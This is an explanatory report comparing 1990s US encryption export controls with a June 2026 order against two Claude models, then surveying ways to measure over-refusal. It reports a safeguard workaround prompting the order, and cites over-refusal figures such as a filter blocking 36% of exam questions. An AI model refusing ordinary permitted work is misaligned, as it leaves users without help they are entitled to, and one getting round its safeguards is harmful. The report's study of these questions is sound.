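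The institute's estimate depends on less direct losses. A student project at Stanford University lists these as lost sales of encryption software, lower confidence in online commerce, the resulting drop in purchases of networking equipment, and "spillover" effects. Estimating each one requires guessing how people would have behaved if encryption had been stronger. The institute's highest figure is nearly three times its lowest.

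Nobody can check either forecast against what happened, because both assumed an unchanged policy and the government lifted most of the controls in 2000. The industry's estimate was for that year and the institute's covered 1998 to 2002, so the predicted losses could not have occurred in full.

Lost sales also overstate the loss to a country's economy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains. The economic cost is the lost gain from trade, which is usually only a fraction of the sale. Suppose an American firm loses a $1 million order for computers that would have cost $900,000 to build. If the workers and parts go into other computers, the country loses about $100,000. The Service, which advises Congress, put this kind of loss from export controls on all products at between $500 million and $14 billion in recent years.

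The correction matters a lot for the industry's estimate because computers are expensive to build. It matters less for software, since another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, and a firm that loses a $1 million order loses nearly $1 million in profit. The Congressional Research Service also notes that some economists would raise its figures.

The subcommittee described one case that suggests how losses in encryption could spread to other products. Brokat, a German company, began by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. After about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in 10% of its revenue or less, because Brokat had used it to win customers for other products. An estimate limited to encryption sales would miss about nine tenths of what American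 firms lost to Brokat. But the subcommittee chose this one company to illustrate its point, and it also wrote that encryption controls were not the only factor in success.

Rumours also did damage. The subcommittee reported that foreign governments and security companies often told customers that all American products had a back door for the US government. This was false, but Washington's enthusiasm for key recovery made the claim easy to believe.

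### Did the controls keep strong encryption out of foreign hands?

The controls could protect American intelligence only if foreigners had trouble getting strong encryption elsewhere. Researchers at the company Trusted Information Systems began counting foreign encryption products in 1993, and by December 1997 they had found 656 in 29 countries. About a year and a half later, an updated count in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 in 35 countries. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The list also included products from Russia and Iran.

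At least 167 of the 805 foreign products used algorithms with longer keys than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be comparable, and found foreign firms whose websites warned customers about American red tape and weak encryption. Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a 1998 Cato Institute paper, described foreign products as at least as good as American ones. Wolfe pointed out that cryptographers outside the United States knew the mathematics too. The 128-bit algorithm IDEA came from Switzerland.

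Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of Hoffman and colleagues' survey. The researchers found most of the new products through web searches, so they often had to rely on the makers' own descriptions. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had found that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. It also found that customers couldn't tell, and sometimes chose them over American products that looked weaker. American firms could therefore lose a sale to a foreign product that protected the customer no better.

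Campaigners sometimes overstated the numbers. *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a commentary from the advocacy group FreedomWorks, cites the Economic Strategy Institute for the claim that more than 470 foreign firms make encryption products. The December 1997 survey counted 474 foreign companies, but that total included firms that only distributed the products.

Even an accurate count shows only that foreign buyers could have found a strong product, not how many did. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge, which crosses borders easily. The controls had been "reasonably effective" for American hardware but were much harder to enforce for software, which anyone could send over a network.

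These findings suggest that by 1999 the controls no longer stopped foreign governments or criminals from getting strong encryption if they were willing to look for it. But the controls probably did delay strong encryption in the ordinary products that people used without thinking about security. The NSA and the Commerce Department had found in 1996 that American software still dominated world markets, and most people keep their software's default settings.

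### What the government got in return

The government's case rested mainly on that delay. Many foreign officials, companies and criminals would use American software as shipped, with keys that American agencies could break. The controls could help intelligence agencies even if all of those users could have downloaded stronger encryption.

According to the House Judiciary Committee, the Clinton administration also argued that allies would dislike the effect on their police if the United States lifted the controls, and that American firms might gain little because other countries would respond by restricting imports. The National Research Council also took the second argument seriously. All the major producing countries already controlled exports to some extent, though often less strictly than the United States.

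The government did not publish the value of the intelligence, and could hardly have done so, since listing successful intercepts would have shown foreign governments which of their messages to protect. Critics could therefore put dollar figures on the losses, but the government had no comparable figure to offer in response.

The National Research Council's committee was in a better position than most critics to weigh the controls' costs against their benefits to intelligence, because 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. The *Executive Summary* (1996) reports that those 13 considered the classified details unnecessary for a sensible debate about the policy as a whole. The committee accepted that the controls had helped American intelligence, but expected that help to decline as encryption spread. It judged that relaxing the rules was worth some short-term loss of intelligence.

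The committee also argued that overly strict controls could harm American intelligence. American suppliers had to give the government their technical specifications, under a promise of secrecy, to get an export licence. If foreign customers turned to foreign suppliers, the NSA would find it harder to keep track of the products in use. The committee thought American intelligence would be better off if the world used American products with 56-bit DES than if it used foreign products with stronger encryption.

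But the committee recommended relaxing the controls progressively rather than abolishing them. The government would start by allowing free export of 56-bit DES, and would allow stronger products for approved companies that would give access to their data on a lawful request. The committee said that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. Its study is therefore good evidence that the 40-bit limit was too strict by 1996, but it is also evidence that the controls had achieved something.

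### Programmers in court

The controls affected researchers because publishing a program on the internet counted as exporting it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program, in 1991. Copies soon reached other countries, and the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

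By then people around the world were using PGP, so the investigation recovered nothing. It did leave Zimmermann facing a possible prosecution and legal bills for about three years. Printed books were exempt from the controls, so his supporters published PGP's source code (the instructions that a programmer writes) on paper, exported the books legally, and had volunteers in Europe scan the pages back into a working program.

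Philip Karn, a network engineer, tested the same distinction deliberately. In 1994 officials told him that he could freely export a textbook containing complete programs for strong encryption. When he asked about a diskette with the same programs, they classed it as a defence article that needed a licence. There was some logic to this, since retyping a program from a book takes time and care, but it would have delayed a foreign intelligence service only briefly.

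Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal court in Washington ruled against him. It held that courts could not review the government's decision to class a product as a munition. It also held that the restriction did not violate the First Amendment right to free speech, because it was narrowly tailored and did not depend on what the program expressed. The first holding is more worrying for anyone whose product is wrongly classed, because it means a court will not check whether the classification was correct. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 for reconsideration under the government's new rules.

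Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, he had wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented and the program that carried it out. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking, because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards. In 1997 it ruled in his favour on the publication of his scientific papers, algorithms and programs. The House Judiciary Committee notes that the court did not rule out all regulation of encryption.

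In May 1999, an appeals court panel agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1998 a federal judge ruled against him, reasoning that source code mainly makes a computer do something, much as hardware does. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the ruling and held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export regulations.

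None of the three lawsuits ended in a final appeal judgment that struck the controls down. Junger's case established, in the states under that appeals court, that a program is a form of speech, although the government can still regulate it with a good enough reason. Bernstein's dispute took up several years of his early academic career. Court records don't show how many other researchers kept a program to themselves to avoid the trouble.

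### How the rules ended

The government relaxed the controls in steps between 1996 and 2000. The table combines the House Judiciary Committee's account with the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

| Date | What an American firm could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally 40 bits or fewer without a special licence |
| From the end of 1996 | 56 bits, if the firm committed itself to key recovery; the Commerce Department took over licensing of non-military products |
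| Under the policy of September 1998 | 56 bits after a single review; longer keys to foreign subsidiaries, and to industries such as banking, insurance, health care and online retail in 46 countries |
| From January 2000 | Any key length to most customers after a single review, except in countries that the United States classed as supporting terrorism |

Under the 1998 policy, the government tried to separate legitimate users from others by industry and country. A hospital in a listed country could buy strong encryption freely, while a small charity there might need a licence, however harmless its purpose. Browser and server makers adapted by adding a certificate that let a browser switch from weak to strong encryption when it connected to an approved institution, such as a bank. The certificates became unnecessary in 2000, when firms could export browsers with strong encryption.

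The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* from the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, lists those that survived: a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern. The bureau's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* had presented the same approach as a way to protect privacy and information security while giving law enforcement updated tools.

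CCIA (2000), the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate for state AI laws, welcomed the new export regulations as "truly a sea change". It said its members unanimously believed the controls had, on balance, weakened electronic security. By then the government had several reasons to change course, including public demonstrations that weak keys could be broken, lawsuits and pressure from industry.

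Congress was also considering bills that would have required looser controls. One that the Senate discussed in June 1999 would have let firms export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. The controls would then have applied only where they could still keep such encryption from foreign buyers, though officials would have had to decide whether a foreign product was as strong as advertised. The bill would also have immediately lifted controls on all products with keys of 64 bits or fewer.

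### Weak modes that outlived the rules

The controls still left users exposed to attack 15 years later, a harm that none of the estimates from the 1990s had included. When a browser connects securely to a website, they first agree on an encryption method from a list that each supports. American websites had to work with the weak browsers that foreigners used, so programmers put export-grade methods on the list. After 2000 nobody needed these methods, but many servers still accepted them, and in 2015 and 2016 researchers found three ways to exploit them.

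These attacks targeted another kind of key, whose length can't be compared directly with the 40 or 56 bits of the ciphers above. The browser and server use this longer key to agree on a shorter secret key. An attacker can break the longer key by solving a mathematical problem, such as splitting a large number into its prime factors, which takes far fewer steps than trying every possible key. The National Research Council had therefore recommended about 1,024 bits to protect a 56-bit DES key, but export-grade methods used 512.

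FREAK, an attack that researchers disclosed in March 2015, let someone who controlled part of the connection, such as a café's wireless network, alter the opening exchange so that the server offered a 512-bit key, as it would have to an export browser from the 1990s. The user's browser had not asked for this key and should have rejected it, but errors in several widely used programs made them accept it. The researchers could break such a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same temporary key for long periods, so an attacker could use one broken key against many visitors.

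Logjam, disclosed that May, was similar, but it exploited a flaw in the rules browsers and servers followed to agree on an encryption method, rather than a programming error in the browser. Most of the vulnerable servers also used the same published number in their calculations. After about a week of preparatory computation for that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in a minute or two.

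DROWN, an attack disclosed in March 2016, worked against websites that seemed up to date. Some servers still accepted SSLv2, a 1995 version of the web's encryption system that included export-grade methods. An attacker could record a user's strongly encrypted connections, then send the server many SSLv2 requests. The weakly encrypted replies revealed enough to decrypt roughly one recorded connection in 900. Even an organisation whose website had dropped SSLv2 could be exposed if a forgotten mail server still accepted it and used the same key.

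The researchers who disclosed the three weaknesses scanned the internet to see how many websites were vulnerable:

| Weakness | Share of the million most popular sites | Share of sites with certificates that browsers trust |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | 9.6% | 36.7% |
| Logjam | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN | 25% | 22% |

Thirty-three percent of all web servers that offered encryption were vulnerable to DROWN. The shares should not be added together, because one site could have all three weaknesses. They also count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not people harmed. An attacker using FREAK needed a position on the victim's network and a victim with a faulty browser. The DROWN researchers had no reason to think anybody had used the attack before they announced it.

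The export rules deserve only part of the blame. DROWN also relied on a separate flaw in how SSLv2 handled keys, though the export-grade methods greatly reduced the computing power it needed. Without the controls, some software from the 1990s would probably have used 512-bit keys anyway, because longer keys were slow to process on the computers of the time. Software makers and server operators also left the old methods in place for 15 years when they could have removed them, because the methods caused no visible trouble and removing them might have cut off customers with old machines. OpenSSL, an encryption library that runs on a large share of the world's web servers, stopped offering export-grade methods by default only in March 2015, after the disclosure of FREAK.

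## What did the US order against two Claude models cost in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export law to restrict two AI models made by Anthropic, 26 years after the United States lifted most of its controls on encryption. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

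### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a small number of trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to give access to either model to anyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, wherever they lived, including its own foreign staff.

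The government was reportedly worried that someone had found a way round the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

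On 26 June Lutnick sent another letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, so Fable 5 remained unavailable (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models and that it would begin restoring access the next day (notice reposted by Willison, 2026). Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that Commerce had never explained the controls.

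### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters are quick to issue, and secrecy makes sense when the danger is a flaw that attackers could exploit. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the danger is real. The public could read this letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

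Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when a product is at unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The most disputed step was to treat remote use as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never the model's parameters or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that using software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce power over remote access. Its sponsors presumably think Commerce lacks that power now.

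US law treats some events inside the country as exports. If a company in California gives controlled source code to a Chinese engineer, this counts as a "deemed export" to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule covers only the release of technology or source code and excludes object code (the form of a program that a computer runs), even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

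Commerce could reply that access to a model gives away more than that, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of this practice, known as distillation. Harvard Law Review answers that if sharing object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could laboriously extract information from it, giving access to a model shouldn't either. The legal analogy is good, but the practical worry remains, since Anthropic says distillation has already worked.

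The worldwide scope was also new. The military-intelligence regulation covers a limited set of countries, but the order treated Canadians the same as Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person "without precedent".

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which a single answer could count as controlled technology if someone needed the information in it to develop a controlled product. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not name a controlled product.

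Whether or not the government was right about the danger, its novel use of the law caused a separate problem, because Anthropic had no published standard it could have met before the release. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI services over the internet, especially security tools, could face the same treatment if Commerce extends its reasoning.

### Who lost what

Customers lost Fable 5 for about 18 days but still had Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. It scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%, according to the Center for AI Safety. Anthropic charged $50 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output from Fable 5 and $25 from Opus, so customers who chose Fable 5 presumably thought it was worth the extra money.

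The interruption was probably worst for companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every tool that used either model, reroute it, check the replacement against their promises to customers, and work out which of their staff were foreign nationals. The firm sells compliance work, and its advice doesn't show what companies did. But a large company with many such tools probably had to do some of this work.

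Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security company Veracode, argued that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers, because companies use the same models to find flaws in their own code (Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). The exempted partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and any other organisations with access waited longer to get it back. Members of Project Glasswing could presumably go back to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models were unaffected.

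From 12 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best models without a licence. The exemption of 26 June restored their access only to Mythos 5. The government's legal argument was strongest for these employees, because staff who work directly with a model's parameters probably do receive the technology. Anthropic did not say in its statement how many employees the order covered or what work they had to stop.

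The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). He said this when nobody knew how long the order would last, and losing access for 18 days is a weak reason to emigrate.

**Users abroad.** Foreign users at first lost no more than Americans did, because Anthropic had cut off everyone. That changed on 26 June, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced AI chips to China would stop Britain from using American models. The cloud analyst David Linthicum thought foreign customers might gradually switch to domestic models, though he added that Europe had no real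 alternative. Such a switch would be a larger loss than 18 days of access, but so far it is only a guess.

Legion LegalTech, an American startup that makes litigation technology, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statutes. Because Legion also has employees in Canada, part of the firm would have lost access even if Anthropic had managed to keep Fable 5 running for Americans.

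Legion claimed a contractual right to Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also said that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). This is the most specific claim of harm by any customer, but it is hard to believe in full, because the model had been public for only three days and a plaintiff seeking an urgent injunction has to allege serious harm. Fable 5 may have mattered more to Legion's plans than to its existing product.

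The outcome of *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is unclear. Commerce withdrew the order seven days after Legion sued, which left the judge with nothing to vacate. Courts usually dismiss such a case as moot, although a plaintiff can sometimes continue by showing that the government is likely to repeat its conduct. Unless Legion did so, no court has decided whether remote use of a model is an export.

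### What it cost Anthropic

Anthropic was preparing to go public when the order arrived, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The order raised the question of what investors would pay for a company whose best product the government could switch off. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before the order with new ones made on 18 June, while the order was in force.

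| Forecast | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, median | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Latest date in the 80% range for the share sale | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Market value 90 days after the sale, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after the sale, low end of the 80% range | $750 billion | $627 billion |

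FutureSearch expected the main damage to come from disclosure. Anthropic would have to describe an active order as a risk in its prospectus, the regulator would ask more questions, and the share sale might slip into 2027 or later. It expected revenue to hold because Claude Code, Anthropic's fastest-growing product, ran on models the order did not cover. After Commerce withdrew the order, FutureSearch raised the low end of its valuation back to about $720 billion.

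The fall from $750 billion to $627 billion was in the low end of the forecast range, not a loss of $123 billion. The order may not account for all of it. The high end rose at the same time, from $1.60 trillion to $1.84 trillion, and FutureSearch attributes the higher median to the stock-market debut of SpaceX. A forecast that can widen in both directions within days isn't precise enough to isolate the effect of one event. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the median date in the June forecast, so the feared delay did not happen.

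The company's accounts don't show an obvious loss either. The whole shutdown fell in the quarter that ended on 30 June. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of about $1 billion for that quarter. Subtracting that revenue from the half-year total gives about $4.7 billion for the previous quarter. Growth that fast could hide the loss of several hundred million dollars. In the following quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, but Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes that loss to the cost of computing power.

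Reuters saw Anthropic's prospectus before the company filed it publicly in October. In it, Anthropic lists the order among the government actions that could hurt its business, and warns that similar action could follow and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't evidence that customers left. Reuters reports no figure from the prospectus for sales lost in June.

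The US order may also have harmed other developers. Linthicum warned that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. At the government's request, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of the Mythos exemptions. But an executive order of 2 June had already set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new models, so OpenAI might have staged the release even without the action against Anthropic.

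### Needless, or a reasonable request refused?

Anthropic disputes the order, arguing that the reported technique gave attackers nothing new. It says a demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any workaround. Dozens of security executives signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security. They called the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Wysopal, who signed it, said the usual remedy would have been to tell the company and let it fix the problem.

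The signatories have relevant expertise, and their view fits with what defenders say about the overlap between attack and defence. But Anthropic's claim is about what the demonstration produced, while the government may have been worried about what else the same method could produce. Anthropic itself had decided that the model without safeguards was too dangerous for the public. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people can easily get past the safeguards, Fable 5 could carry the same kind of risk. Semafor also argues, in *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, that Anthropic risks losing the moral high ground by defending Fable as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

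The main question is how far the technique went. Anthropic says it was narrow. It says thousands of hours of testing before the release, some of it with the US government, found no method that broadly defeats the safeguards. It also says it expected narrow workarounds, which it thinks no developer can yet prevent, and relied on monitoring to catch people who used them. The government has published nothing to contradict this. In early June, officials had reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public couldn't look there for an independent answer.

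David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, took the opposite view on 13 June, saying that Anthropic had "refused to fix" the weakness and that the matter was "easily resolved". Semafor also reports that the company had brushed off the White House's concerns. Anthropic had written on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Both accounts could be partly true. If officials raised the problem in conversation and Anthropic's engineers thought it trivial, the officials would remember a refusal where Anthropic remembered a disagreement about the facts.

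Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new safeguard classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. This supports Sacks on one point, that Anthropic could fix the problem quickly. It doesn't show how serious the problem was, because Anthropic's best product was switched off and the company would have built the classifier even for a minor problem.

Some observers suspected a different motive. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Just Security asked why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, either officials were treating Anthropic differently or they believed Fable 5 was much more capable without its safeguards than the demonstration suggested. AISI's results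 for the earlier Mythos Preview make the second explanation plausible.

On the public evidence, the order was too broad and poorly matched to the danger, even if the danger was real. A workaround is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, but the letter restricted only foreigners, including those in allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. A short deadline for a fix, or a suspension of Fable 5's security functions alone, would have addressed the reported weakness more directly and left biologists, lawyers and programmers with a working model. Root.cz's Czech report *Federální vláda nařídila Anthropicu zablokovat Fable a Mythos cizincům* supposes that the government did not expect Anthropic to cut off everybody. If so, officials underestimated the disruption their order would cause.

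### How it compares with the encryption controls

Critics immediately compared the order to 1990s limits on software exports. The security researcher Peter Girnus said earlier attempts to limit such exports had generally failed, though he also blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a munition. Root.cz recalled a time when Czechs could not get ciphers stronger than 56 bits.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
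|---|---|---|
| What the government controlled | Mainly copies of programs leaving the country | Any use by a foreign person, even online or inside the United States |
| What foreigners could use instead | Hundreds of foreign products, some of them strong | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other public models |
| Who could comply | Firms that made a weaker version for export | Anthropic, only by cutting off all its users |
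| Duration | Most of a decade | 18 days |
| Evidence of benefit | Mostly secret, though a committee with security clearances accepted that there was some | None published, apart from the new classifier |

The comparison with PGP is weakest on whether such controls can work. No government could get the copies back once PGP was public, but Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening because it controls the servers the model runs on. Girnus's lesson therefore applies much less to hosted models than to open-weight ones, which people can copy as they copied PGP. Because a hosted model can be withdrawn from everyone at once, a mistaken order also does more harm in the short run. American customers could still legally buy strong encryption at home in the 1990s, but in June 2026 they lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

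The two cases also differ on foreign availability. Washington couldn't control a strong cipher from Switzerland, so its existence was a reason to think the controls futile. GPT-5.5 is an American model on an American company's servers, and Commerce could have sent OpenAI a letter too. If GPT-5.5 really was as capable, the order was incomplete or unfair to Anthropic, which is a different complaint from futility. The 1990s argument would apply in full only if a foreign or open-weight model could do what the government feared, and GLM-5.2's work on the Hugging Face log doesn't show that one could.

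The encryption controls also harmed users differently, because weak encryption left them exposed to anyone who could break it. A customer who went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 lost some help but was no easier to attack, unless she was relying on the stronger model to find flaws in her own software. The benefits differed too. The encryption controls protected the government's ability to read messages, while an order against a hacking tool might prevent break-ins. Evidence that the encryption controls weren't worthwhile therefore can't settle whether an AI control would be.

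Under the encryption rules, a company could at least tell whether its product was restricted by counting the bits in its key. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could do something similar for AI by listing the technical features that worry it in a temporary category for new technologies. Developers could then check a model before releasing it. But the government would have to revise the list far more often than it revised the limit on key length, because AI models have been improving faster than computers did in the 1990s.

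Much of the damage from the encryption controls, such as the weak methods left in web servers, also took years to build up, while this order lasted only 18 days. A longer order, or a series of short ones, could have similar effects. FutureSearch expects investors to keep allowing for another order now that they have seen one, and a foreign bank choosing a model for the next five years has the same reason to do so.

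## How can these costs be measured?

Forecasters could estimate the June order's effect on Anthropic in dollars because investors put a price on the company. A question that a filter blocks has no such price, so developers and researchers mostly count the blocks, which they do in four ways.

| Measure | How people get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Send a fixed set of harmless prompts and count the refusals | How often real users ask such questions |
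| False positive rate on real traffic | Sample real requests and find the share of harmless ones that the filter blocks | Which users get blocked, and how much each block matters |
| Fallback rate | Count the requests that pass to a weaker model | Whether the filter was right, and how much worse the answer was |
| Number of complaints | Count bug reports, forum posts and support messages | Everyone who gives up without writing in |

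### Prompts that only look dangerous

General tests of excessive refusal consist mainly of harmless prompts that a model may refuse because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Safe Transformer* (2026). Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. In one setting, the experimental model in *Safe Transformer* refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones.

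Campbell and colleagues mention three later tests. OR-Bench (2024) covers only excessive refusal, CyberSecEval 2 counts false refusals on artificial hacking challenges, and FORTRESS (2025) counts both excessive refusals and successful jailbreaks. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) introduced OverBench, a larger test that also covers only excessive refusal, and recommended reading OverBench results alongside a test of justified refusals.

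Combining the two kinds of error in one score is harder than it looks. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) does so for XSTest with the formula

error = 250/450 × (share of safe prompts refused) + 200/450 × (share of unsafe prompts answered)

On XSTest, a model that refuses every prompt has an error rate of 56%, and one that answers every prompt, however dangerous, has an error rate of 44%. The second model scores better only because XSTest has 50 more safe prompts than unsafe ones. The error rate weights wrong refusals and wrong answers by the number of safe and unsafe prompts in the test, not by how bad anyone judges each error to be.

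Few of these general prompts resemble a virologist's protocol or a log of an intruder's activity, so specialists built their own prompt sets for BioSecBench-Refusal, and *Defensive Refusal Bias* used real prompts from a student competition.

### How one model scored 0.01% and 36%

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, compares how often several Claude models refuse harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them through Anthropic's programming interface and 0.49% on Claude.ai, the consumer service, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to the model.

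In the anonymous test by seconds0, the same model's filter had blocked 36% of 120 exam questions. Both results can be right, because Anthropic tested the model without the classifiers that screen its live traffic, while seconds0 tested the service that customers used, and the prompts were different. A biology student who relied on Anthropic's figure would have expected almost no refusals, but the service blocked all 15 high-school biology questions in the seconds0 test.

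The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Many researchers search for set phrases such as "I can't help", but the accuracy of this method varies. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of how refusals affect tests for bias, checked 67 flagged replies by hand and found that 63 were real refusals. The other four were substantive answers with a flagged phrase in the middle. Campbell and colleagues' phrase search was much less accurate, so refusal rates from different studies may not be comparable.

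Leaving refusals out of a score can hide the cost. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the harmless sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. One of the two scoring conventions that the paper compares drops refused items, which leaves more than a third of the harmless sequences out of Sonnet 5's false positive rate.

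### The rates that developers publish

A filter's error rate on real traffic is more informative because it reflects what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gave some of the first such figures for Anthropic's filters, which were classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported on another Anthropic design that needs less compute.

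| System | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Improved 2025 version, rules on several kinds of weapon | About 1.74% | Claude.ai traffic, described as a false positive rate |
| Improved 2025 version, rules on chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations |
| Older design in the 2026 comparison | 0.073% | Production traffic refused |
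| New design, December 2025 | 0.05% | All queries flagged, rightly or wrongly |

The prototype shows how much a filter can burden legitimate users when its designers put robustness first. Sharma and colleagues then expanded their list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples.

The 0.38-point increase is about 19 conversations out of 5,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. Sharma and colleagues also report that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry-related queries, so chemists were probably wrongly blocked more often than the average user.

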